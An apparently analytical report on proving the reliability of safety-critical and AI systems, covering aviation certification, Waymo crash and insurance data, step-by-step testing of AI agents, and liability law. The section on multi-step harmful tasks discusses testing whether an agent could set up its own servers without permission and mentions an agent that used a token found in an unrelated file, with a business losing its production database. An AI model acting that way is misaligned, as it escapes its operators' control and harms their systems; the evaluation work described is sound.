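A function that keeps an airliner under control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation, according to the industry rule that Levy and Perl describe. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the system for about 3 billion hours without a failure. This would take roughly 340,000 years with one unit running day and night, or 340 years with a thousand units, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the software.

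Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that worked. For example, fixing faults as testing reveals them and extrapolating the falling failure rate saves little time, because the last faults are the rarest and finding them takes about as long as the test engineers hoped to avoid.

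Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on redundant programs failing independently. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Checking each program takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred machines can finish in about four months. But if one failure in a thousand affects both programs, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Only a test lasting hundreds of millions of hours could detect that. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

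Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record should lead a person to believe. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another t hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of a billion is about one in a million. Only someone who had strong evidence before the test began could reasonably be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such evidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They concluded that each adds some confidence, but not nearly enough to support a failure rate like one in a billion per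 hour.

### How aviation copes

Aviation handles the problem with two standards. Under ARP4754, which covers the whole aircraft and its systems, engineers list the functions, work out how bad the failure of each would be, and set a tolerable rate, which is one in a billion hours for failures that could destroy the aircraft. They can calculate rates for hardware because they have measured how pumps and sensors wear out. For software they use DO-178C, whose development rules get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. At the strictest level, programmers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to the finished program, and neither does IEC 61508 for the software in a boiler's safety switch.

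Aviation regulators set numerical thresholds, but nobody verifies software against them. Regulators accept a careful process instead, because experience suggests that it works. Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set numerical thresholds for very complex systems and verify them, but it supports only the first part of that claim.

Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. However, the claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and the aircraft's insurers had to pay whether or not this counted as a software failure.

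DO-178C is poorly suited to learned systems because a trained network's parameters do not each trace back to a written requirement. The standards body EUROCAE, in coordination with the European regulator EASA, has set up a working group to find a way to certify such networks.

### How far a car has to drive

Cars kill people more often than airliners do, which makes the testing problem smaller. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked it out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that wants to show a rate no higher than that, with 95% confidence, must drive

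3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years.

A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of the same driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale. Much of the evidence would have to come from cars already carrying passengers, and in the ten years since, a good deal of it has come from them.

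### Claims over 25.3 million miles

The most useful evidence for an insurer comes from a partnership between Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). The partnership began in 2022 (Waymo, 2023). Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. There were no injury claims, and property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers.

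In 2024, Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re and colleagues extended this to 25.3 million miles by adding Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the rate of liability claims, which other people make against the vehicle's insurance, with the rates for two groups of human drivers. One was the general driving population, adjusted to match the zip codes where Waymo operates. The other was drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features.

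| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The percentages imply that average drivers would have had roughly 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because Waymo's counts are small, the true reductions could differ from the measured ones. With nine property damage claims, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average over that distance is about 4 to 17 claims, which puts the reduction between about 77% and 95%. With two injury claims, the reduction is between about 71% and 99%.

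Waymo and Swiss Re both had an interest in the result, since Waymo wants to sell rides and Swiss Re would like to sell cover for them. Waymo researchers also co-wrote the study. Waymo still describes it as under peer review and cites no later study of claims. However, claims are harder to manipulate than most safety data, because claimants have a strong reason to file them. The number of claims also depends on motor liability law and how quickly injured people file, as well as on driving. An insurer using the count would want to check that enough time had passed for late claims to arrive.

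### Crash data to June 2026

US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Comparing its reports with police records, it says they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than average drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's rates and mileage.

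| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 2 |

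Zero serious crashes is stronger evidence of safety in Los Angeles than in Atlanta. Average drivers would almost never cover the Los Angeles distance without a serious crash, but they would cover the Atlanta distance without one about 15% of the time, so Atlanta's record is weak evidence.

Waymo chose the method, which raises the human injury figures to allow for an estimated 32% of crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be smaller but still 74%, compared with 82%.

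Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with 1,692 federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

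Collision Repair Mag, a trade publication, compares Waymo's crash record over about 50 million miles with 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

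The IIHS results vary more by city than Waymo's own do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure rests on about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate of four crashes per million miles, a person would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that Waymo weights the human figures towards the busy districts where its taxis work, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs.

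Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage data. They also limit their findings to the vehicles they studied, so an insurer asked to cover a different operator can't rely on Waymo's rates.

### What the miles don't cover

For frequent, moderate losses such as dented doors and minor injuries, insurers have better evidence on driverless cars than on almost any other AI system. The evidence covers hundreds of events. A claims study and two crash comparisons found differences from human drivers in the same direction, and those differences are too large to be luck.

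Waymo says that it has driven too few miles for a finding about fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo includes crashes in its data regardless of fault, so the death of a speeding driver who hit a stopped Waymo taxi would count. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports they used, which end in December 2024.

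An insurer also has to worry about the rare claim that costs more than all the others combined. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine property damage claims cost $5,000 and each of the two injury claims cost $50,000. The total is $145,000, or a little over half a cent per mile. If the fleet also causes one $50 million judgment every 250 million miles on average, that adds 20 cents per mile, about 35 times as much. A 25.3-million-mile record would contain no such judgment about 90% of the time, so the claims study is only weak evidence that a fleet doesn't have this problem.

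A single rare crash can also be enough to shut down a company's driverless programme. Teoh and colleagues mention two examples, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each one. The fleet covered about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a new release would need about a month without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. It would need about 18 months without a death to show the same for deaths, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Waymo evaluates each new release before it goes on the road, and a release presumably shares most of its behaviour with the previous one, so the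 old record is still some evidence of its safety. But that record provides little evidence about a new fault, which would reach the whole fleet at once.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines what an insurer should expect when a driverless fleet moves to a new city. Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes of every severity between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The crash rates per million miles were 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The average of three cities predicted the rate in the fourth badly, and the prediction was worst for Phoenix.

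The Austin rate is probably too high. Jang had no monthly mileage for each city, so he allocated the total according to each city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. That gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but Waymo's totals show about 10 million in the first half of 2026 alone. On Waymo's measure of injury crashes, Austin has the lowest rate of any city. An insurer that set premiums by city could therefore rank Austin as the safest city or the most dangerous, depending on which crashes and mileage figures it used.

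Jang then used road layouts, traffic lights, population density and past crashes to estimate how similar other cities are to these four, and made forecasts for three cities before driverless cars had driven there.

| City | Most similar city in the data | Middle estimate, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
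| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The middle estimates are all well below the lowest rate that Jang observed anywhere. This is probably because the model attributes most of the observed crash rate to the software version that does most of the driving, and the forecasts seem to leave out that version's effect. The middle estimates are therefore no basis for a premium. The ranges are more informative. The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom, even though the model used data from more than 100 million miles driven elsewhere. Jang estimates that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before the data could reliably show whether matching similar cities improves the forecast.

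Some driving conditions are missing from the record. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of its cities gets much snow, unlike Denver and Boston.

### Harmful tasks with several steps

AI developers have the same difficulty with rare events when they test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers without permission. The agent will almost always fail the whole task, which reveals very little, so developers often test it one step at a time. In October 2026 Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many failed attempts it takes to support a given upper bound on the chance of success.

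Suppose a task has four steps and the agent gets a million attempts, each at a single step. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of the agent finishing is at most 1 in 10,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, about 1,200 tests, 300 at each step, are enough if the agent fails all of them. That record rules out success rates above about 0.3% at all four steps at once. 0.3% to the fourth power is roughly 1 in 10 billion, which over a million attempts gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Testing the whole task from start to finish would take about 37 billion failed runs to support the same bound.

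The saving is much smaller if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because supporting the same bound then takes about 16 million tests instead of 1,200. Many real agents fall in between because they save their work only at some points. If the number of attempts grows 10,000-fold, the number of tests required grows about tenfold when every failure erases everything, a hundredfold when the agent can save its progress halfway, and 10,000-fold when it keeps everything.

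The developer should therefore run hardly any tests on steps that the agent will almost certainly get through in the available attempts, and divide the rest of the testing budget equally among the steps that remain hard. Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted login, slightly reduce the number of tests needed, because the agent uses up attempts repeating them after each restart. In one six-step example, accounting for this reduced the required tests from 78 to 63.

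Testing each step separately relies on the unchecked assumption that no hidden condition raises the agent's chances at every step together. Suppose one installation in 300 contains a forgotten administrator password that gets the agent through every step. The true chance that an installation comes to harm is then at least 1 in 300, more than 30 times the promised limit. Testers who work only in a clean copy of the system would never find the password. The two aircraft programs with a shared fault have the same problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo showing that if the parts of a redundant system can fail together in any pattern, testing them separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

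The agent might also complete the task by a route that nobody divided into steps. It could skip the login by finding a copy of the data elsewhere, just as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file.

An operator can influence which calculation applies. If the retailer erases its agent's memory and working files after every failed session, an attacker who wants to steer it through four steps has to start again each time, and a modest number of tests can give useful evidence about the risk. An insurer could reasonably make this reset a condition of cover. It would have to check that the reset is complete, though, because erasing the agent's memory does not remove accounts the agent opened elsewhere or passwords it emailed to somebody.

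## How liability law treats proofs and failure rates

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to others, so an insurer has to know how courts would treat the evidence about an AI system. Civil courts don't generally demand certainty and usually decide for the side whose account is more likely than not to be true. A mathematical proof doesn't necessarily protect a company from claims, and publishing a failure rate of 0.2% isn't necessarily an admission of liability. Whether either helps the company depends on the rule under which the victim sues.

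### Negligence and the Hand formula

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care towards somebody to whom it owes that care. What counts as reasonable depends on what the company knew or should have known. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

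B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution removes only part of the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss that it would prevent.

Suppose the retailer sells electric heaters, and customers ask its agent where they can safely use them. The agent's developer publishes a test in which 0.2% of the answers to such questions were unsafe, for example because they approved a heater next to a bath. The retailer's agent answers 10,000 of these questions a year, so about 20 answers will be unsafe. If one unsafe answer in 50 leads to an injury, and an injury costs $100,000 on average, the expected harm is

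20 × (1/50) × $100,000 = $40,000 a year.

Paying someone to check every answer that mentions water would cost $15,000 a year and prevent $32,000 of harm, or 80% of the total. The check costs less than the harm it prevents, so a retailer that skips it is negligent.

The published rate makes the injuries foreseeable. Without it, the retailer could argue that it had no reason to expect unsafe advice. But a measured rate can also protect the retailer. If the rate were 0.02%, the check would cost $15,000 and prevent only $3,200 of harm, so skipping it would be reasonable. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and a jury may react badly to a company that did. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire, partly because Ford had known about the fuel tank's weakness and weighed the cost of fixing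 it against the expected injuries.

A company that avoids measuring its system's failure rate gets little protection under negligence law, because it is also responsible for what it should have known. If reviewing each answer costs $2, the retailer could have tested 3,000 answers for $6,000. With a true failure rate of 0.2%, it would have found about six unsafe answers. A victim could argue that skipping the test was itself negligent.

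A proof changes both sides of the formula. If the retailer had ordinary code replace any answer about a heater with the manufacturer's printed instructions, this hard limit would cut P to roughly the chance that one of its assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the code recognises every heater. The limit is also cheap, so a retailer without it may look careless even if no competitor has one. In a similar case in 1932, two tugboats, including the T.J. Hooper, had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Hand held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The more widely developers sell cheap hard limits, the harder it will be to justify an agent without one.

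A low average failure rate is a weaker defence when the victim can point to a specific careless act. A driver with 30 clean years who runs a red light is still negligent. If a Waymo taxi hits somebody, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is evidence that deploying the taxi was reasonable, but the victim can still argue that Waymo knew about a particular software fault and didn't fix it.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

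The retailer probably can't pass the blame to the developer of its agent's language model when a customer sues. The best-known decision on this is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024).

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

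Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

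The claim was based on negligence, so evidence of testing could have mattered. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. With a measured error rate and a record of corrections, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. Few companies would pay to make that argument over a C$650 claim. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary, and a retailer should expect the same result elsewhere. The retailer can try to recover the money from the chatbot's developer if their contract allows.

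### Strict liability for products

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. An early argument for this rule was about insurance. In Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Company (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote separately that the manufacturer should pay even without negligence, because the risk of injury "can be insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". He assumed that some bottles would always explode. The court adopted strict liability in 1963.

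In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a crack in one bottle out of a million. A low failure rate is no defence, because the victim received a defective bottle. Every copy of a program is the same, so courts would normally treat a software fault as a design defect. A victim could still argue that an AI system's unsafe answer is a manufacturing defect because it departs from the developer's written specification. If courts accept this argument, a specification that a developer wrote for a safety proof could help people who sue the developer.

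Many American courts judge design defects by a risk-utility test, which requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Suppose the heater agent's developer could have cut the unsafe rate from 0.2% to 0.05% by adding a second model that checks each answer for 10 cents. For the retailer's 10,000 questions, the second model would cost $1,000 and prevent 15 unsafe answers, or $30,000 of harm on the earlier assumptions. The developer would struggle to defend leaving it out, even if it had tested the original design on a million conversations, because testing helps only by showing how the two designs compare. In practice this test is close to the Hand formula, except that the court examines the product instead of the company's conduct.

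Other courts use a consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. California uses both tests, but reserves this one for cases that ordinary users can judge from experience. Publishing a 0.2% rate probably wouldn't help the developer under this test, because few people expect a shop to recommend a heater beside a bath, and even fewer read test reports. A developer that proves one narrow property and then advertises the agent as "provably safe" can make its position worse by raising customers' expectations far beyond what it proved.

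American courts haven't resolved whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies, at least for defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the question.

### Warranties

A warranty is a promise in a contract about what the buyer will get. If the goods don't match the promise, the seller has broken the contract, even if it wasn't careless. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods, a factual statement that forms part of the bargain can create a warranty even if the seller never uses that word.

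If the developer warrants that the agent will never refund more than $500, a single refund of $501 is a breach. A developer with a working gate can make this promise at little risk, but one that relies on prompt instructions will eventually break it.

A promise that the agent will err in at most 1% of conversations is harder to enforce. If the retailer checks 500 conversations and finds eight errors, the measured rate is 1.6%, but an agent with a true rate of 1% would make eight or more errors about 13% of the time. If the retailer finds 32 errors in 2,000 conversations, the measured rate is the same, but an agent with a true rate of 1% would make that many or more less than 1% of the time. A court may accept less than 95% confidence, so both sides would have an argument if only the smaller sample were available. The contract should therefore state how many conversations the parties will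 check, who decides what counts as an error, and how many errors amount to a breach.

Business contracts also commonly cap the damages the seller owes, often at the fees the buyer paid in the previous year. A warranty without such a cap is worth more to the retailer than a capped warranty that promises a lower failure rate.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It keeps strict liability and explicitly makes software a product. The explanatory recitals in the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cover software however the customer receives it, including over the internet, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as the manufacturer, so a retailer that presents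 the agent as its own may take on the developer's liability.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of private data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund. It also doesn't cover a business that loses its production database, as PocketOS did.

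The directive covers the customer burned by a heater, but the developer would argue that its agent's advice is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it printed dangerous advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer could compare its agent's advice to that column, and the customer could reply that the software is defective because it chose the advice. The customer's argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to rule on it.

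A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. This could be a problem for companies that sell filters against prompt injection, because even if a filter stops 95% of attacks, each one that gets through is a failure of the filter to fulfil its purpose. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, and no contract term can exclude that liability.

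Under the older law, manufacturers could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the new law, they can't use this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates generally retains control. A test certificate for January's version of an agent will therefore be little defence if an update introduced the defect in June.

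The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which would include test results. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

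A measured failure rate can help show whether a system caused an accident, but only when compared with the rate of other possible causes. Suppose a car's automatic braking system brakes for no reason once in a million hours, and human drivers brake by mistake once in 100,000 hours. If these are the only possible causes of an unexplained stop, the chance that the system was responsible is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the victim will struggle to show that a system fault was the likely cause. If drivers make that mistake only once in 10 million hours, the chance is 10 in 11. A reliable log of what the system did would be better evidence than either rate.

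The state-of-the-art defence protects a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that has published a 0.2% rate of unsafe answers can hardly claim that unsafe answers were undiscoverable. A developer that never tested can't rely on its ignorance, because the defence depends on what science could have discovered, not on what the developer knew. A manufacturer whose verified network failed because of rounding errors would also have trouble calling the defect undiscoverable, because Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have published attacks that use such errors to fool verified networks. The defence might still work for a fault so rare that no practical test could have found it.

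### Where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date from 9 December. The 1985 law continues to govern older products, so both laws will apply for years. Each country must pass its own version of the directive by 9 December, a deadline that has not changed.

Many countries will be late in adopting the directive. In August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve more had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). In Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, 13 countries had reported no significant progress, although its list of finished countries omits Lithuania and Germany. In Sweden, a parliamentary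 committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Victims generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a late country they may have only the old law for now.

The national versions also differ in ways that affect evidence. Finland doesn't allow the state-of-the-art defence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive. German courts will be able to order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence even when they are not parties to the case. An insurer that covers one product across Europe therefore covers somewhat different risks in each country.

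Britain is no longer bound by EU directives, but it may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

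### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over negligence instead of a defective product. According to the proposal's third recital, reproduced by EU Monitor, when an AI system comes between a person's careless act and the damage, its opacity, autonomy and complexity may make it nearly impossible for the victim to prove the connection. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

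The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right argued that the EU already has enough rules in the AI Act. The AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law because it regulates developers and operators but doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

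Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination are therefore left to other laws, mostly national ones. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a national decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly. In countries without such rules, a customer who loses money may find it easier to prove fault if the company has published its failure rate. Companies there have more reason to keep test results secret than they do under the Product Liability Directive, where refusing to disclose them leads to a presumption of defect.

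### Machines in the EU and driverless cars in Britain

Regulators also decide what evidence a company needs before it may sell a system. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take nearly opposite approaches.

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government, must assess it. An example might be a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes close. The rule can be read as exempting a network that no longer learns after it leaves the factory, even though it could be just as unreliable. Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and a hard limit on movement is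 a natural way to do this. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate for these systems.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union's digital omnibus on AI (2026), which took effect in July, amended it, so manufacturers need the amended text to know their exact duties.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the government must write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer overall. Because this standard concerns results, a developer can use a good safety record as evidence however its software works. A proof that the car obeys a rule would help only if following the rule makes crashes less likely. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

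The "careful and competent" standard is more demanding than the benchmark that Waymo and the IIHS used, which was human drivers in general, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Suppose careful and competent drivers have 60% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, a figure invented for illustration because police records do not sort drivers by how careful they are. An 82% reduction against the average driver would then be a 55% reduction against careful and competent drivers, because 0.18/0.40 is 0.45. If the 60% also held for the crashes that the IIHS counted, the 35% reduction it found in San Francisco would become a crash rate about 63% higher than that of careful and competent drivers. Somebody will have to estimate the real figure before anyone can apply the standard to crash data.

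British law decides who pays after a crash separately from whether a vehicle may drive on the roads. Under legislation from 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### A failure rate fixed by a public authority

Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme in which a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, and the conditions in which it applies, before the developer tests its system with RoMA. They compare this to setting a speed limit. A society that allows 70 miles an hour accepts some deaths at that speed because it also values getting places quickly. Testing can't determine how many deaths are acceptable, so they argue that the public should debate the number openly before a system goes on sale and be able to revise it later.

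Levy and Perl claim in their abstract that setting the number would have direct implications for civil liability, but the paper says only that a certified rate "may" become a legal benchmark, and it leaves the consequences to others. They also hope that certificates will move responsibility from operators to developers, who are better placed to test the system. After Moffatt, an operator shouldn't count on this shift when a customer sues.

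A pass mark could protect companies from paying for harm they could easily have avoided. Suppose an authority allows unsafe answers in up to 0.5% of conversations about heaters. The retailer's agent, at 0.2%, passes. If passing were a complete defence, the retailer could skip the $15,000 check, and its customers would bear $32,000 of avoidable injuries a year. American law already gives makers of some medical devices similar protection. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims that its design was unsafe.

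A maximum failure rate doesn't have to be a complete defence. A driver who does 70 in thick fog, for example, can be negligent without breaking the speed limit. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The EU directive has a defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but it probably wouldn't apply, because a rule that permits up to 0.5% unsafe answers doesn't require anyone to give them. The official rate could still influence a court's view of how much safety people are entitled to expect.

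British safety regulators already combine a fixed limit with a duty to reduce risk further. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under a similar rule, the retailer would meet the 0.5% limit but still have to pay for the $15,000 check.

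A certificate is less useful to a company if it doesn't protect against lawsuits, so some companies would not obtain one voluntarily. That is a reason to make the test compulsory for dangerous systems, but not to give immunity to companies that pass it. The limit would still be useful to insurers, because a system that exceeded it would be hard to defend in court.

### Which evidence each rule rewards

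The table shows how much each type of evidence helps a defendant, or a company seeking approval. In the table, "proof" means a proof of the property whose failure would have caused the harm, because a proof of anything else helps very little.

| Rule | Proof or hard limit | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Helps, and may become expected if it is cheap | A low rate helps, while a high one makes the harm foreseeable |
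| US manufacturing defect | Helps only to show that no defect occurred | Makes no difference once the victim proves the defect |
| US risk-utility test | Helps, but is also a possible alternative design | Helps if no reasonable design does better |
| US consumer-expectation test | Helps little, and can hurt if advertised too broadly | Helps little |
| Warranty | Makes an absolute promise safe to give | Makes a promise about averages safe to give |
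| EU Product Liability Directive | Can help rebut a presumption | Can help on causation, but weakens the state-of-the-art defence |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Helps to show that the machine stays within its limits | Helps the outside assessor, but no rate guarantees approval |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Helps indirectly | Central, because the standard is comparative |

The value of a proof or a measured failure rate in liability law depends on the legal question. A proof is most valuable where the company has made an absolute promise, or where the harm could only have happened if the proved property had failed. A measured rate matters more where a court or regulator has to compare alternatives. Once a victim has established a manufacturing defect, neither makes any difference.

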